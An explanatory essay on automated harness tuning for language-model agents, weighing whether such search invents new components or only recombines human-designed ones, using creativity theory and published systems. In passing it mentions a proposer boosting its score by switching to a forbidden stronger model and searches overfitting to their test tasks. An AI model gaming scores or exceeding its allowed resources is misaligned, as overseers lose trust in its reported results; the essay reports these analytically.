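# Can automated harness tuning produce new ideas, or does it only recombine human-designed parts?

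## What harness tuning is and what is disputed

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a document or run the code it has written, so engineers write a program around it. That program chooses the text the model receives, gives it tools such as a search engine or a command line, runs the tool calls the model writes, stores notes between steps and decides what happens to the output. This program, including its prompts, is the *harness*. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) compares it to an operating system, which hides complexity behind a simple interface. A model and its harness together make an *agent*, a system that can work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming assistants, are examples.

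People still build most harnesses by hand, reading through failures, adjusting something and trying again. *Harness tuning* automates that work. A program or an AI agent proposes changes to the harness, tests them and keeps those that score well, without changing the model. Tuned harnesses now often beat hand-built ones on benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of search can produce new ideas or only recombines parts that people designed.

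### Why the harness matters when the model is fixed

Harness tuning changes a model's output without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. It can do this because the output also depends on the input, which the harness controls. For example, if a question asks for a figure from a contract the model never saw in training, rewording the question won't help. But if the harness adds the relevant clause to the prompt, the model can read the figure there. A harness can also call the model several times and take the most common answer, which reduces random errors, or run the model's code and give the model the error message.

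The choice of harness has a large effect on benchmark scores. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks at a computer's command line. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, hand-built harnesses pass between 13.9% and 35.5% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they pass between 58.0% and 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top figure from the published code. The model matters more here, since the worst Opus harness beats the best Haiku one, but the gap between the best and worst harnesses is over twenty points with either model. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that automated tuning raised the score on the same benchmark from 69.7 to 77.0 with the model unchanged.

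There are limits to what a harness can add. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents tune harnesses for GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model, on five benchmarks. The best setup raised average accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, from 7% to 26%. Scores barely moved on mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which the model had to solve by reasoning alone, and a budget four times as large did not help.

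### The search loop

Details differ between systems, but most follow roughly this course:

1. Start with one or more working harnesses and a set of tasks that a program can score.
2. Run each harness on the tasks. Save the scores and the *traces*, which are full logs of the prompts, tool calls and outputs.
3. Let the *proposer* read the code, scores and traces and write a changed harness. The proposer is the part of the search that writes the next candidate, nowadays usually a coding agent.
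4. Check that the candidate runs at all.
5. Score it on the same tasks.
6. Select: build on the candidate if it did well, or go back to an earlier one.
7. Store the code, score and traces in an *archive* that later proposals can draw on, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Lee and colleagues define the goal through an expected score. In a simplified notation, the value of a harness $H$ is

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\tau, x)\big]$$

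Here $x$ is a task drawn at random from the collection, and $\tau$ is the trace that results when the model attempts that task inside $H$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks and the model's randomness. The search keeps the model fixed and varies only $H$ to find the harness with the highest $J$.

In their system, the proposer is Claude Code, and a typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The proposer may look at anything in the archive, and in the most demanding setting it opened a median of 82 files per round. It has no set rule for choosing which earlier harness to build on, whereas *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses a tree search to choose which line of candidates gets the next expensive test.

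### One round on an invented harness

Take a small agent that answers factual questions from a collection of documents. The agent and all the numbers attached to it are invented. Its harness fits in a few lines:

```python
def answer(question):
    passages = retrieve(question, k=3)
    votes = []
    for i in range(5):
        reply = ask_model(question, passages)
        if reply == "not found":
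            reply = ask_model(question, passages)  # one retry
        votes.append(reply)
    return most_common(votes)
```

The harness retrieves the three passages that best match the question and prompts the model for an answer. If the model outputs "not found", the harness prompts it once more. It runs this procedure five times and returns the majority answer.

The tuner runs this harness on 1,000 questions, and the harness gets 62% right. The proposer reads the traces of the 380 failures and finds that in 210 of them the right passage was not among the three. The retry was useless in those cases because it gave the model the same question and the same passages. The proposer writes three candidates.

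| Harness (invented) | Change | Score in the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | 62% |
| A | five passages instead of three, seven votes instead of five | 64% |
| B | before the retry, the model rewords the search query and the harness retrieves again | 70% |
| C | the prompt forbids the reply "not found" | 59% |

Candidate C made the results worse because the model started guessing. All three go into the archive with their traces, and B becomes the starting point for the next round.

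The 70% probably overstates B's accuracy. The tuner picked B because it did best on these questions, and the proposer had read the failures on them before writing it. A fair estimate requires *held-out tasks*, which the search never used. On 1,000 held-out questions, the starting harness gets 61% and B gets 66%, so the gain shrinks from eight points to five.

To find out where the gain comes from, the tuner runs an *ablation*, which means removing one component and measuring how much performance falls. Without the reworded query, B is the starting harness again, and its score on the held-out questions drops five points to 61%. Without the majority vote, B's score drops two points to 64%.

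Real searches have the same problem with inflated scores. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes an earlier study of harness development in which gains shrank or reversed on held-out tasks, and some of the added mechanisms were in code that never ran. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks for the search and the final score because they considered the benchmark too small to split. They checked the harness for leaked answers, but the score still comes from tasks used in the search. Their other two experiments used separate test sets. Small task sets also make scores noisy. Ursekar and colleagues searched on 50 GAIA questions, and on a set that size, the score of an agent that gets half the questions right typically varies by about seven percentage points by chance.

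In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks used to search for a better harness separate from those used to test it. Their priority was lowering the harness's running cost rather than raising its score. Starting from an existing coding harness called Pi, their agents worked from 152 proposed directions and 535 practice environments, and ended up with four mechanisms. The researchers froze the harness before testing it on EdgeBench, a benchmark that played no part in the search. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the four mechanisms together cut the text passing through the model by 49% and scored 42.0, against 44.8 for plain Pi. One mechanism used alone, which replaces bulky old tool outputs with a short excerpt and a way to fetch the rest, scored 47.2. Liu and colleagues singled it out after seeing the EdgeBench scores, so its score is biased somewhat upward. Because the components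 of a harness interact, an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect, measures that component's value only in combination with the others.

### Primitives, closed menus and open code

A *primitive* is a component that the search treats as a ready-made unit. The primitives in the invented harness are retrieval, the retry and the majority vote. A *recombination* is a candidate built only by selecting, arranging and adjusting known primitives.

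A *closed menu* is a search space in which every candidate is a choice from a list of components written by people. For example, the tuner might be allowed to choose only how many passages to retrieve (1, 3, 5 or 10), how often to retry (0, 1 or 2) and how many votes to take (1, 3, 5 or 7). This menu contains 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 harnesses, and its author could list them all before the search begins. It includes Candidate A, but it would include Candidate B only if someone had put "reword the query" on the list.

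In an *open code space*, the proposer may write any program that fits the interface, which here means any function that takes a question and returns an answer. The proposer can now write B, as well as endless other programs, most of them useless. But open code doesn't make B original. Rewording a query before searching again is a standard trick, and B is assembled from a model call, a retrieval and a retry. A *new primitive* would have to match no known component, do a job of its own and be reusable in other designs.

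Real systems fall between these two poles. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) classifies two earlier systems, AgentSquare and Archon, as recombining separate modules. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) likewise assembles harnesses from typed primitives, which are components with declared kinds of input and output, so that one can replace another. Lee and colleagues' system is near the other end, since each candidate is a standalone Python program. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) falls in between, with a proposer that edits real code but works from a documented set of components, which its designers preferred to "an unconstrained space". Even the most open searches have some restrictions. Ursekar and colleagues forbid the proposer to switch to a stronger model or read the held-out tests.

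### The two positions

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, argue that a search over programs can find designs nobody has written down. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so a search over Python code can in theory reach any possible agent, including "novel building blocks". They also expect learned agent designs to replace hand-designed ones, as learned features did in computer vision. In their system, a model programs one new agent after another and reviews each draft twice for novelty. On a set of grid puzzles, the best agent combined ingredients that had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12 into an elaborate feedback mechanism, which Hu and colleagues call an innovation.

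A sceptic can read the same run as recombination, because the archive started with five designs by human researchers and the run joined three earlier ideas. More generally, the sceptic can argue that people invented retrieval, retries and votes, and also wrote the text from which the proposer learned to program, so even when it writes a component that isn't on any menu, it draws on what people have already published. On this view, an open code space differs from a menu only in having many more options.

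The sceptical view, that agents only recombine human ideas, appears in the literature more as an empirical finding than as a principle. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, come closest to holding it. They had coding agents design machine-learning methods for six tasks and found that 96.8% of the results stayed within the range of choices already present in human methods. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) reports much the same for agents that design computer hardware, which it found "much stronger at recombination" than at original design. Neither study is about harnesses, and Yang and colleagues describe what current agents do without claiming that they could do nothing else. The stronger claim, that whatever learned from people can only rearrange what people knew, would also apply to human engineers, who learned from other people too. Whether that defeats the claim depends on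 what counts as new.

A higher score doesn't show which position is right. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied closely related systems that improve programs for mathematics and programming contests through repeated mutation and selection. They see no clear consensus on what such systems achieve, and they list four things that can produce a better score: new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas the model already had, and overfitting to the test. In the invented example, A is retuning and B is recombination, and part of B's eight-point gain was overfitting.

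The answer matters for forecasts because many people expect AI-driven research to start with the harness. Weng thinks AI systems are unlikely to begin improving themselves by rewriting their own weights, and expects near-term progress to come through harnesses that then help automate research on the models. *Evo-Bench* (2026) describes harness evolution as generally considered the first step toward self-improvement. If tuning produces new primitives, later rounds can build on them, and progress could continue for a long time without new ideas from people. If it only recombines existing parts, the gains may still be big, since a lot of useful engineering is recombination and few people have the patience to test hundreds of arrangements. But those gains should level off once the search has found the good arrangements, until human researchers or a better model supply new parts. A forecaster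 who extends a rising benchmark curve into the future is therefore assuming that tuning produces new primitives.

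## Deciding what counts as a new idea

Candidate B in the invented search rewords the query and retrieves again before the retry. Nothing in the tuner's archive had done that, but engineers already knew the technique, so whether B counts as new depends on whether a judge compares it with the archive or with what engineers already knew. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, calls an idea *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if nobody else has ever had it either. Plainer names for these are *new to the system* and *new in history*.

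Boden gives BACON, a family of programs that researchers at Carnegie Mellon began in the 1970s, as an example of a system whose ideas were new to it but not new in history. The programs derived Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from measurements that scientists had recorded centuries earlier. Another program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that Boden counts as new in history. The chip won a patent, which requires that the invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

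"New to the system" is harder to apply when the proposer is a language model. BACON had no stored copy of Kepler's law, but a model trained on a large share of published text has probably processed many descriptions of rewording queries. B is new to the system if "the system" means only the archive, but probably not if it includes the model, so anyone claiming novelty has to specify which definition they are using.

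### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts ideas by how they come about. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity works inside a *conceptual space*, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules. It finds ideas that the rules already allowed but nobody had reached. *Transformational* creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's standard example of this is benzene. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not arrive at a ring by exploring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

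Boden takes exploration and combination seriously too, though transformation gets the most attention. She thinks that most of what even great scientists do is exploration, and that combination is the hardest of the three for a computer. Any program can join stored concepts endlessly, but picking the combinations worth having takes a large store of knowledge about the world. She wrote that in 2009, and language models have since supplied a good deal of the missing knowledge. If she was right about the obstacle, a proposer that combines known parts well does something that programs used to do badly.

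She also admits that the border between exploring and transforming isn't sharp, because any change to the rules, however trivial, allows something that wasn't possible before. She advises counting superficial tweaks as exploration and judging case by case whether a change is superficial.

### Rules for the space and rules for the search

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make these ideas precise. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, describes a creative system with four main parts, given here in simplified notation:

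- $U$ is the universe, which contains every possible item, finished or unfinished.
- $R$ is the set of rules that decide which items belong to the space. The space is $C = \{c \in U : R \text{ admits } c\}$.
- $T$ is the set of rules for moving around, which pick the next items to consider from those found so far.
- $E$ is the set of rules for evaluating an item.

The closed menu of 48 harnesses offers four options for the number of passages, three for the number of retries and four for the number of votes. For this menu, $U$ could be all programs. $R$ admits only programs that follow the menu, so $C$ has 48 members. $E$ is the score. $T$ could be the tuner's method of changing one setting at a time and keeping the change only if the score rises.

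Boden did not separate $R$ from $T$, so her account misses the case where a harness is in the space but the tuner cannot reach it. Suppose ten passages and seven votes work well together, but either change alone lowers the score. The settings allow the combination, so it belongs to $C$, but this tuner, which changes one setting at a time, will never reach it. Letting the tuner change two settings at once alters $T$ and makes the combination reachable without changing the space. Wiggins compares an expert organist with a beginning student, both harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. They follow the same rules of harmony but differ in technique.

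The separation also weakens the idea that transforming a space is better than exploring it. Finding a rare and excellent harness in a fixed space might well be a breakthrough, while adding "nine votes" to the menu would not be, even though it changes $R$ and admits twelve more harnesses.

$T$ can also produce items that $R$ excludes, which Wiggins calls *aberration*. For example, a proposer might improve its score by switching to a stronger model, which Ursekar and colleagues forbid. The people running the search can then widen $R$ to admit the item, or correct $T$ so that it no longer produces such items.

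Wiggins's main claim is that transforming a space is the same activity as exploring one, carried out at the level of the rules. The rule sets $R$ and $T$ are themselves expressions in some language, so one can treat all possible rule sets as a new universe. That universe has its own rules for which rule sets are well formed, how to rewrite one into another, and which are worth having. A new rule set is worth having, at minimum, if it yields an item that the old one didn't yield and that $E$ values. Boden replied that a real difference remains, because only transformation alters any of the space's initial rules. The two claims are compatible, since Wiggins describes the process, which is the same at both levels, and Boden describes what happens to the original space.

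### Whether rewriting a harness counts as transformation

A harness is a set of rules for an agent, and harness tuning rewrites those rules. Whether this counts as transformation depends on how one describes the space.

Suppose the space is the set of answers that the question-answering agent can give. The harness determines that set, so changing the harness changes the rules. On this description Candidate A is transformational, because retrieving five passages instead of three lets the model give answers that depend on the fourth passage. Now suppose the space is the set of all programs that take a question and return an answer. Every harness is a point in that space, and the tuner moves between points while the interface and scoring rule stay fixed. On this description writing a new harness is always exploration, however original the harness is.

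Turing (1950) discussed the same puzzle in his paper on whether machines can think. If a machine's rules fully describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind", and he invited a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In harness tuning, the search loop is like the constitution, and the harness, which tuning changes, is closer to ordinary law.

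Wiggins adds a condition for true transformation. He thinks the creator must be in some sense aware of the rules it is applying, well enough to write them down and rework them. Most harness tuning fails this condition. A coding agent that reads a harness file has access to that harness's rules, which random mutation lacks, but those rules belong to another agent. The search usually doesn't cover the coding agent's own prompt and tools.

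So the label "transformational" is of very little help in deciding whether an idea is new. Wiggins more usefully remarks that the rules of an interesting space must come from outside the individual creator, normally from agreement among people in the field. For harnesses, that suggests judging a candidate by how far it departs from the designs and components that builders already know.

### What "only" means if all invention recombines

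According to an old argument, nobody ever departs from known parts. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter (1934) wrote that to produce means "to combine the things and forces within our reach", and that methods of production differ only in how they combine them, in a passage reproduced in AcaWiki's *The theory of economic development*. The economist W. Brian Arthur extended the idea to technology. The Santa Fe Institute's page on his book *The Nature of Technology* describes invention as solving problems by putting existing pieces together. According to INET Oxford's summary of the US patent record, most innovation since the 1870s fits that description.

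If this is right, the sceptic's complaint that harness tuning "only recombines" is much weaker, since the same would be true of the jet engine. The sceptic also has to say what the parts are. Every Python program recombines Python statements, so at that level the complaint is trivially true of any harness. It becomes a substantive claim if the parts are retrieval, retries and votes, because a single harness that did more than recombine them would disprove it. What counts as a part also changes over time. Retrieval was once a combination of text matching and sorting, and now a harness builder calls it as one function.

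Arthur's own theory also allows for novelty beyond recombination. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) writes that most new building blocks come from combining existing ones, but occasionally one comes from a technology that captures a newly discovered phenomenon. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) studied radical cases such as radar and the turbojet and found that invention links a need with an effect that can satisfy it. When existing methods fall short, the inventor has to look for a new principle, meaning a new idea of an effect to use.

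This carries over to harnesses quite well. A majority vote exploits the effect that a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another while its right answers agree. Retrieval exploits a model's ability to use facts it reads in the prompt. A judge who suspects a new primitive can ask what effect it exploits and whether any known component already exploits that effect. If one does, the candidate is probably a variant of that component.

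### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

One could accept all this and still credit the originality to the people who set up the search. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of that view in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), which discusses the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

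People quote the line without its context. She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine, and a few lines later she predicted that it would influence science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form the engine could use would throw new light on the subject. In an earlier note she suggested the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a suitable form. She seems to have thought a machine could produce complex and unforeseen results without originating anything.

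Turing gave several replies to the objection, some stronger than others. One version says that a machine can never do anything really new, and he responded by asking who can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. His reply shows that the objection applies to people too, but not that machines originate anything.

Turing answered the version of the objection that says a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines surprised him all the time. This is his weakest reply, and he expected his critic to say that the surprise came from the observer's own mental act. Surprise also doesn't reliably show how deep a change goes. Boden recounts that the sculptor William Latham used an evolutionary program that could make only minor changes, such as altering a number, yet he said he couldn't have imagined the images it produced.

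Turing also argued that the objection rests on a fallacy, the assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. People who assume this see no merit in working the consequences out. In the invented search, the designers wrote the retrieval function and the retry, but someone still had to run the harness and read the traces to learn that most failures came from a missing passage and that a reworded query would recover some of them. Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine will often have little idea what is going on inside it, which makes it strange to insist that the machine does only what we know how to order. The same holds for engineers who start a search and can't predict the code it will return. None of this answers the part of Lovelace's objection about where the ingredients of the code came from.

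He also offered an analogy with an atomic pile, which he admitted wasn't a convincing argument. An idea that enters a mind is like a neutron entering the pile. In most minds it leads to less than one further idea on average, so the activity dies out. In a few it leads to more than one, and the activity keeps growing. The arithmetic is simple. If each idea leads to $m$ further ideas on average, and $m$ is below 1, then one idea from outside yields a total of

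$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

ideas, including itself. With $m = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $m = 0.9$ it is 10. At $m = 1$ or above, the sum has no limit. Applied to harness tuning, $m$ would be the number of further new primitives that each new primitive makes possible. A tuner could therefore produce some new primitives and still level off until people supplied more, so a forecaster needs to know how often they lead to others, as well as whether they occur.

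### A five-step scale

Most real changes are partly new, so the scale below sorts changes by how far they depart from a list of known components. The examples are all hypothetical changes to the question-answering harness.

| Step | Kind of change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Adjusted parameter | Five passages instead of three, seven votes instead of five (Candidate A) |
| 2 | Known component added | The model rewords the query, and the harness retrieves again before the retry (Candidate B) |
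| 3 | Known components combined so that they do a new job | If no answer gets three of the five votes, the harness takes the split as a sign that the right passage is missing, and searches again |
| 4 | New primitive | The harness deletes the passage that best supports a reply, prompts the model again, and rejects the reply if it comes back unchanged |
| 5 | New way of describing the problem | Before any question arrives, the model lists the questions that the collection can answer, and the harness matches each incoming question to that list |

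Steps 1 to 3 are all recombination. The dispute about harness tuning is over steps 4 and 5.

Two competent judges can read the same code correctly and still put a change on different steps, because their lists of known components differ. Candidate B is at step 2 if the list includes "query rewording". A judge whose list contains only model calls, retrieval, retries and votes would see three known components joined to do a new job and put B at step 3. The judges need to agree on the list before they look at any candidates, and record its date, because the grades change over time. Adding a majority vote is a step 2 change today, but it may have been step 4 when it was first tried on a language model.

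Judges may disagree for a different reason about the split-vote search at step 3. One says that the vote, which previously chose an answer, now has the new job of detecting a failed search. Another says that this is step 2, because the harness already had a retry and only gained a second trigger for it. Step 3 seems the better grade because the harness can now respond to disagreement among the answers by searching again. Before the change, it searched only once, and a confident wrong answer went straight into the vote.

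The agent is supposed to answer from the documents, but a model sometimes answers from memory or guesses. The deletion check at step 4 tests for this by removing a passage. The reply should change if it depends on that passage.

```python
def ignores_source(question, passages, reply):
    source = best_support(reply, passages)
    rest = [p for p in passages if p != source]
    return ask_model(question, rest) == reply
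```

Suppose no harness on the agreed list contains anything like this function. One judge calls it a new primitive, because it does a job of its own and another harness could use it unchanged. The other judge would say step 2, because the function is an ablation, which researchers do all the time, and this one just runs inside the harness. The answer depends on whether the list covers only harness components or all known methods in any field. The wider list sets a very strict standard, under which even Harvey's idea that the heart works as a pump would count as borrowed, since pumps already existed.

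A component can also look like a new primitive but fail when reused. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary search to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit worked as a primitive radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had included radio reception among the parts, and Boden uses the case against critics who say that artificial systems can never evolve a new kind of sensor. But the circuit's behaviour depended on the position of the monitor, the order in which the switches had been set, and a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The circuit is therefore close to worthless as a component for other designs, even though it is a remarkable step towards new sensors. A harness trick that works only because of a quirk in one benchmark would fail in the same way.

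At step 5, the change replaces "which passage resembles this question?" with "which questions can this collection answer?" A sceptical judge will say the list is an index, one of the oldest tools for searching documents, and will grade the change at step 2. The other judge can reply that the harness now has a principled way to report that an answer isn't in the collection, which the old description of the task didn't provide.

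Step 5 will probably be rare in harness tuning whichever judge is right, because people have already described most of the problem. Critics of BACON made a similar complaint. The programs found mathematical laws in the data, but their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships. On Boden's account, the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether such relationships existed. People also give a harness tuner its interface and its score. The tuner can still redescribe the task if the new description does well on the existing score. Kekulé's ring passed that kind of test, as Wiggins notes, because chemists judged it by how well it explained the data they already had.

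### Keeping usefulness separate

The scale does not measure whether a change is good. Boden's definition of creativity requires an idea to be both novel and valuable. Wiggins defines the two properties separately, calling an item novel if nothing like it existed before in its context and valuable if it is desirable in that context. People judging harness changes should also assess novelty and value separately, because a high score makes a change look more original than it is.

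Candidate B is useful but not new, since it raised held-out accuracy with a standard trick. Now suppose the tuner adds the deletion check to the starting harness, and accuracy on the same held-out questions falls from 61% to 57%. The traces show that when two passages state the same fact, deleting one leaves the other, so the model correctly repeats its answer and the harness discards it. The check is new relative to the narrower list of components, but it is harmful as written.

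In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden expected that AI would have less difficulty generating new ideas than evaluating them automatically. Harness tuning partly avoids that problem because its tasks come with a program that scores the answers, but no such program exists for novelty. Hu and colleagues have a model review its own drafts for novelty, which gives the model's opinion rather than a measurement. A tuner that selects on score alone will therefore build on B and pass over the deletion check, even though a small repair, deleting every passage that states the answer, might have made the check worth keeping.

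## Working out what the search space allows

A closed menu includes the deletion check from step 4 of the scale only if someone has listed it, while a proposer in an open code space could write the check itself. Anyone judging a claimed invention therefore needs to know what the search was able to write. Several systems that look like menus also write new code, so a system's label isn't enough to tell.

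### Counting the designs in a menu

Suppose a harness has four slots, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, and people have written five options for each. The search fills each slot with one option, so the number of possible designs is

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 5^4 = 625$$

If someone writes a sixth option for one of the slots, the number of designs rises to $6 \times 5^3 = 750$. The search can find the good ones among the 125 new designs without further help. But a search of this kind cannot write the sixth option itself, because it can only pick from the list. Once it has found the best of the 750 designs, a larger budget will not improve the result.

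Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, built a real menu with these four slots. They reviewed three years of papers from the main machine-learning conferences and sorted the parts of 16 published agents into the slots, which gave 1,050 combinations. Even this small space was too expensive to test in full. Testing one simple agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands, cost about $60, so testing all 1,050 would have cost more than $60,000. Their search instead uses one language model to pick promising combinations and another to predict their scores, and each prediction costs about 0.025% as much as a real test.

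A fixed set of components can still allow combinations that its designers never considered. When Shang and colleagues searched the combinations at random, the resulting agents beat all twelve hand-built agents they were compared with on four of six benchmarks.

AgentSquare recombines existing modules in only one of its two operations, though *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* labels it recombination. In the other, called module evolution, a language model writes the code for a new module, which only has to accept and return the same kinds of data as the others in its slot. The new module joins the pool, and later rounds can combine it with the rest. The search can therefore add options to a slot, but it can't add a fifth slot or change the workflow that connects the four.

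Switching off module evolution turns AgentSquare back into a closed menu and lowers its average score over the six benchmarks from 0.643 to 0.607. Switching off recombination instead lowers it to 0.553, but most of the gap between the two losses comes from a single travel-planning benchmark, and on the other five they are about equal. So the new modules seem to have helped. Shang and colleagues print one of them in full, from ALFWorld. It generates several lines of reasoning and then has the model criticise and revise the result. This combines two published methods, Tree of Thoughts and Self-Refine, which they also ran as hand-built baselines. The module is a step 3 change at most on the five-step scale, even though the search could have produced something more unusual.

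### Lists of parts that code can join

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a list, packaging common operations from the literature as seven *operators*: Generate, Format, Review and Revise, Ensemble, Test, Programmer and Custom. Ensemble, for example, has a model choose the best of several answers. AFlow connects the operators with Python code instead of placing them in slots, so a design can call the same one repeatedly, in loops and branches. There are $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible sequences of exactly ten calls, not counting the possible prompts.

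The Custom operator widens the search space further, since it sends the model whatever prompt the search has written. AFlow could produce Candidate B from the invented search without a "reword the query" operator, because a Custom prompt can have the model do the rewording. The search can't change the model, its temperature (which controls how random its output is) or the output format, because Zhang and colleagues fixed all three to keep the search manageable.

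Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without the ready-made operators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It still reached 93.1%, slightly above the hand-built methods, and developed structures resembling an ensemble. They consider this a significant step towards full automation. However, in their published instructions for the proposer, they recommend "review, revise, ensemble" and explain that an ensemble generates several answers and then votes on them or checks for a majority. If the run without operators used the same instructions, people had removed the ensemble from the list of parts but left it in the prompt. Judging what a search started with therefore requires reading both the list and the prompt.

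*HarnessX* sounds even more like a closed menu, with its typed primitives and rules for substituting one for another. As the agent works, a loop emits an event at eight points, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns. A *processor* is code attached to one of these points. It receives the event and can pass it on unchanged, modify it, split it into several, block it or halt the run. All processors at a given point accept and return the same type of event, so the search can insert, remove or swap one without breaking the connections to the others.

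HarnessX restricts what code may change at each point in a step. Just before a model call, a processor may edit the latest user message or add another. After a tool call it may change the result, and at the end of a step it may only read. But the processor can contain newly written code, and the Darwin Agent Team describes the edits as open-ended and "not selected from a pre-enumerated set". HarnessX therefore belongs with the open code spaces, although it has more rules than most of them.

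### Open code spaces

Hu and colleagues give their proposer a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for calling the model and formatting prompts. The proposer writes one function, `forward`, which takes a task's information and returns the agent's response. Hu and colleagues point out that a proposer could in theory write the basic functions too, but that making it do so would waste effort.

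Lee and colleagues let the proposer write the whole program, including the prompts, retrieval, memory and order of operations. The proposer's instructions list the files it may not modify, and a candidate that fails an interface check never gets a score. For text classification, they started the search from four types of published harness, which influence what the proposer tries first but don't restrict what it may write later.

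| Search | What it can write | What it can't write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shang and colleagues, recombination only | A choice of one human-made module per slot | Any new module |
| Shang and colleagues, with module evolution | New code inside a slot | A fifth slot, or a different workflow between slots |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts, and Python code that joins operators | A different model, temperature or output format |
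| *HarnessX* | New processors, tools, prompts and settings | Changes that the rules at each of the eight points forbid |
| Hu and colleagues | The whole `forward` function | A different interface or scoring rule |
| Lee and colleagues | A whole harness in one file | Changes to the model or to protected files |

Only the recombination search in the top row is a closed menu. A new primitive is at least possible in all the others.

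### What Turing completeness establishes

Hu and colleagues base their claim about open code on the fact that Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any procedure a computer can carry out. Surprisingly simple machines also have this property. In the 1960s, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proved it for a machine with a few counters and two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1, unless the counter is already at zero, in which case the machine jumps to a different instruction. The counters must be able to grow without limit, and the machine would be extremely slow.

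Using only human-written parts doesn't limit what a harness can express, as long as the search may join the parts with loops and conditions. People designed the counter machine's two instructions without designing, or even imagining, most of the programs that one can write with them. This defeats one version of the sceptic's argument, which says that the search can't go beyond what people designed if people wrote every part.

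A harness can compute only from the information it receives, so no code can recover the contents of a file that the harness has no tool to open. Writing the harness in a universal programming language also doesn't give the fixed model new skills.

The result is almost useless for predicting what a tuner will produce. AFlow's workflows and AgentSquare's evolved modules can also contain arbitrary code, so they pass the same test as Hu and colleagues' system. So does a program that writes random characters to a Python file, since it can express every possible harness, but nobody would expect it to find a good one.

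Published comparisons show that a search can miss better designs that its space can express. Zhang and colleagues ran Hu and colleagues' search for 30 rounds on six benchmarks. Its designs averaged 67.2, while the same model called once, with essentially no harness, averaged 72.8. On difficult mathematics problems, the designs scored 35.4 and the single call scored 48.6. AFlow averaged 80.3 after 20 rounds. When Shang and colleagues tested Hu and colleagues' search, random combinations of human-made modules beat it on four of their six benchmarks.

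Developers of competing methods ran these tests, and Hu and colleagues report large gains over hand-built agents in their own tests. The AFlow comparison also changes both the search method and the space. Shang and colleagues concede that a search over all code might find more sophisticated agents if it ran for longer. Still, at the budgets tested, searching a space that contains every harness in the table gave worse results than searching a menu of 1,050.

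### Twelve choices at one in ten

A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a new component requires 12 separate choices, and the proposer gets each one right with probability 0.1. If nothing works until all 12 are right, the chance of success on one try is $0.1^{12}$, so the search needs on average

$$\frac{1}{0.1^{12}} = 10^{12}$$

tries. If the search can instead recognise each correct choice and keep it, each takes 10 tries on average, and the total is $12 \times 10 = 120$. At one test per minute, 120 tries take two hours and $10^{12}$ take about 1.9 million years. The space and the proposer are identical in the two cases.

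Many real components would fall between these extremes, with the score improving only when every choice in a small group is right. If each group has $k$ choices, the expected number of tries is $\frac{12}{k} \times 10^k$.

| Choices that must be right together | Expected tries |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Some searches work with very small parts. AutoML-Zero, for example, assembled learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations. But these searches rely on testing far more candidates than is practical for a harness tuner. Lee and colleagues typically test about 60 harnesses in a run.

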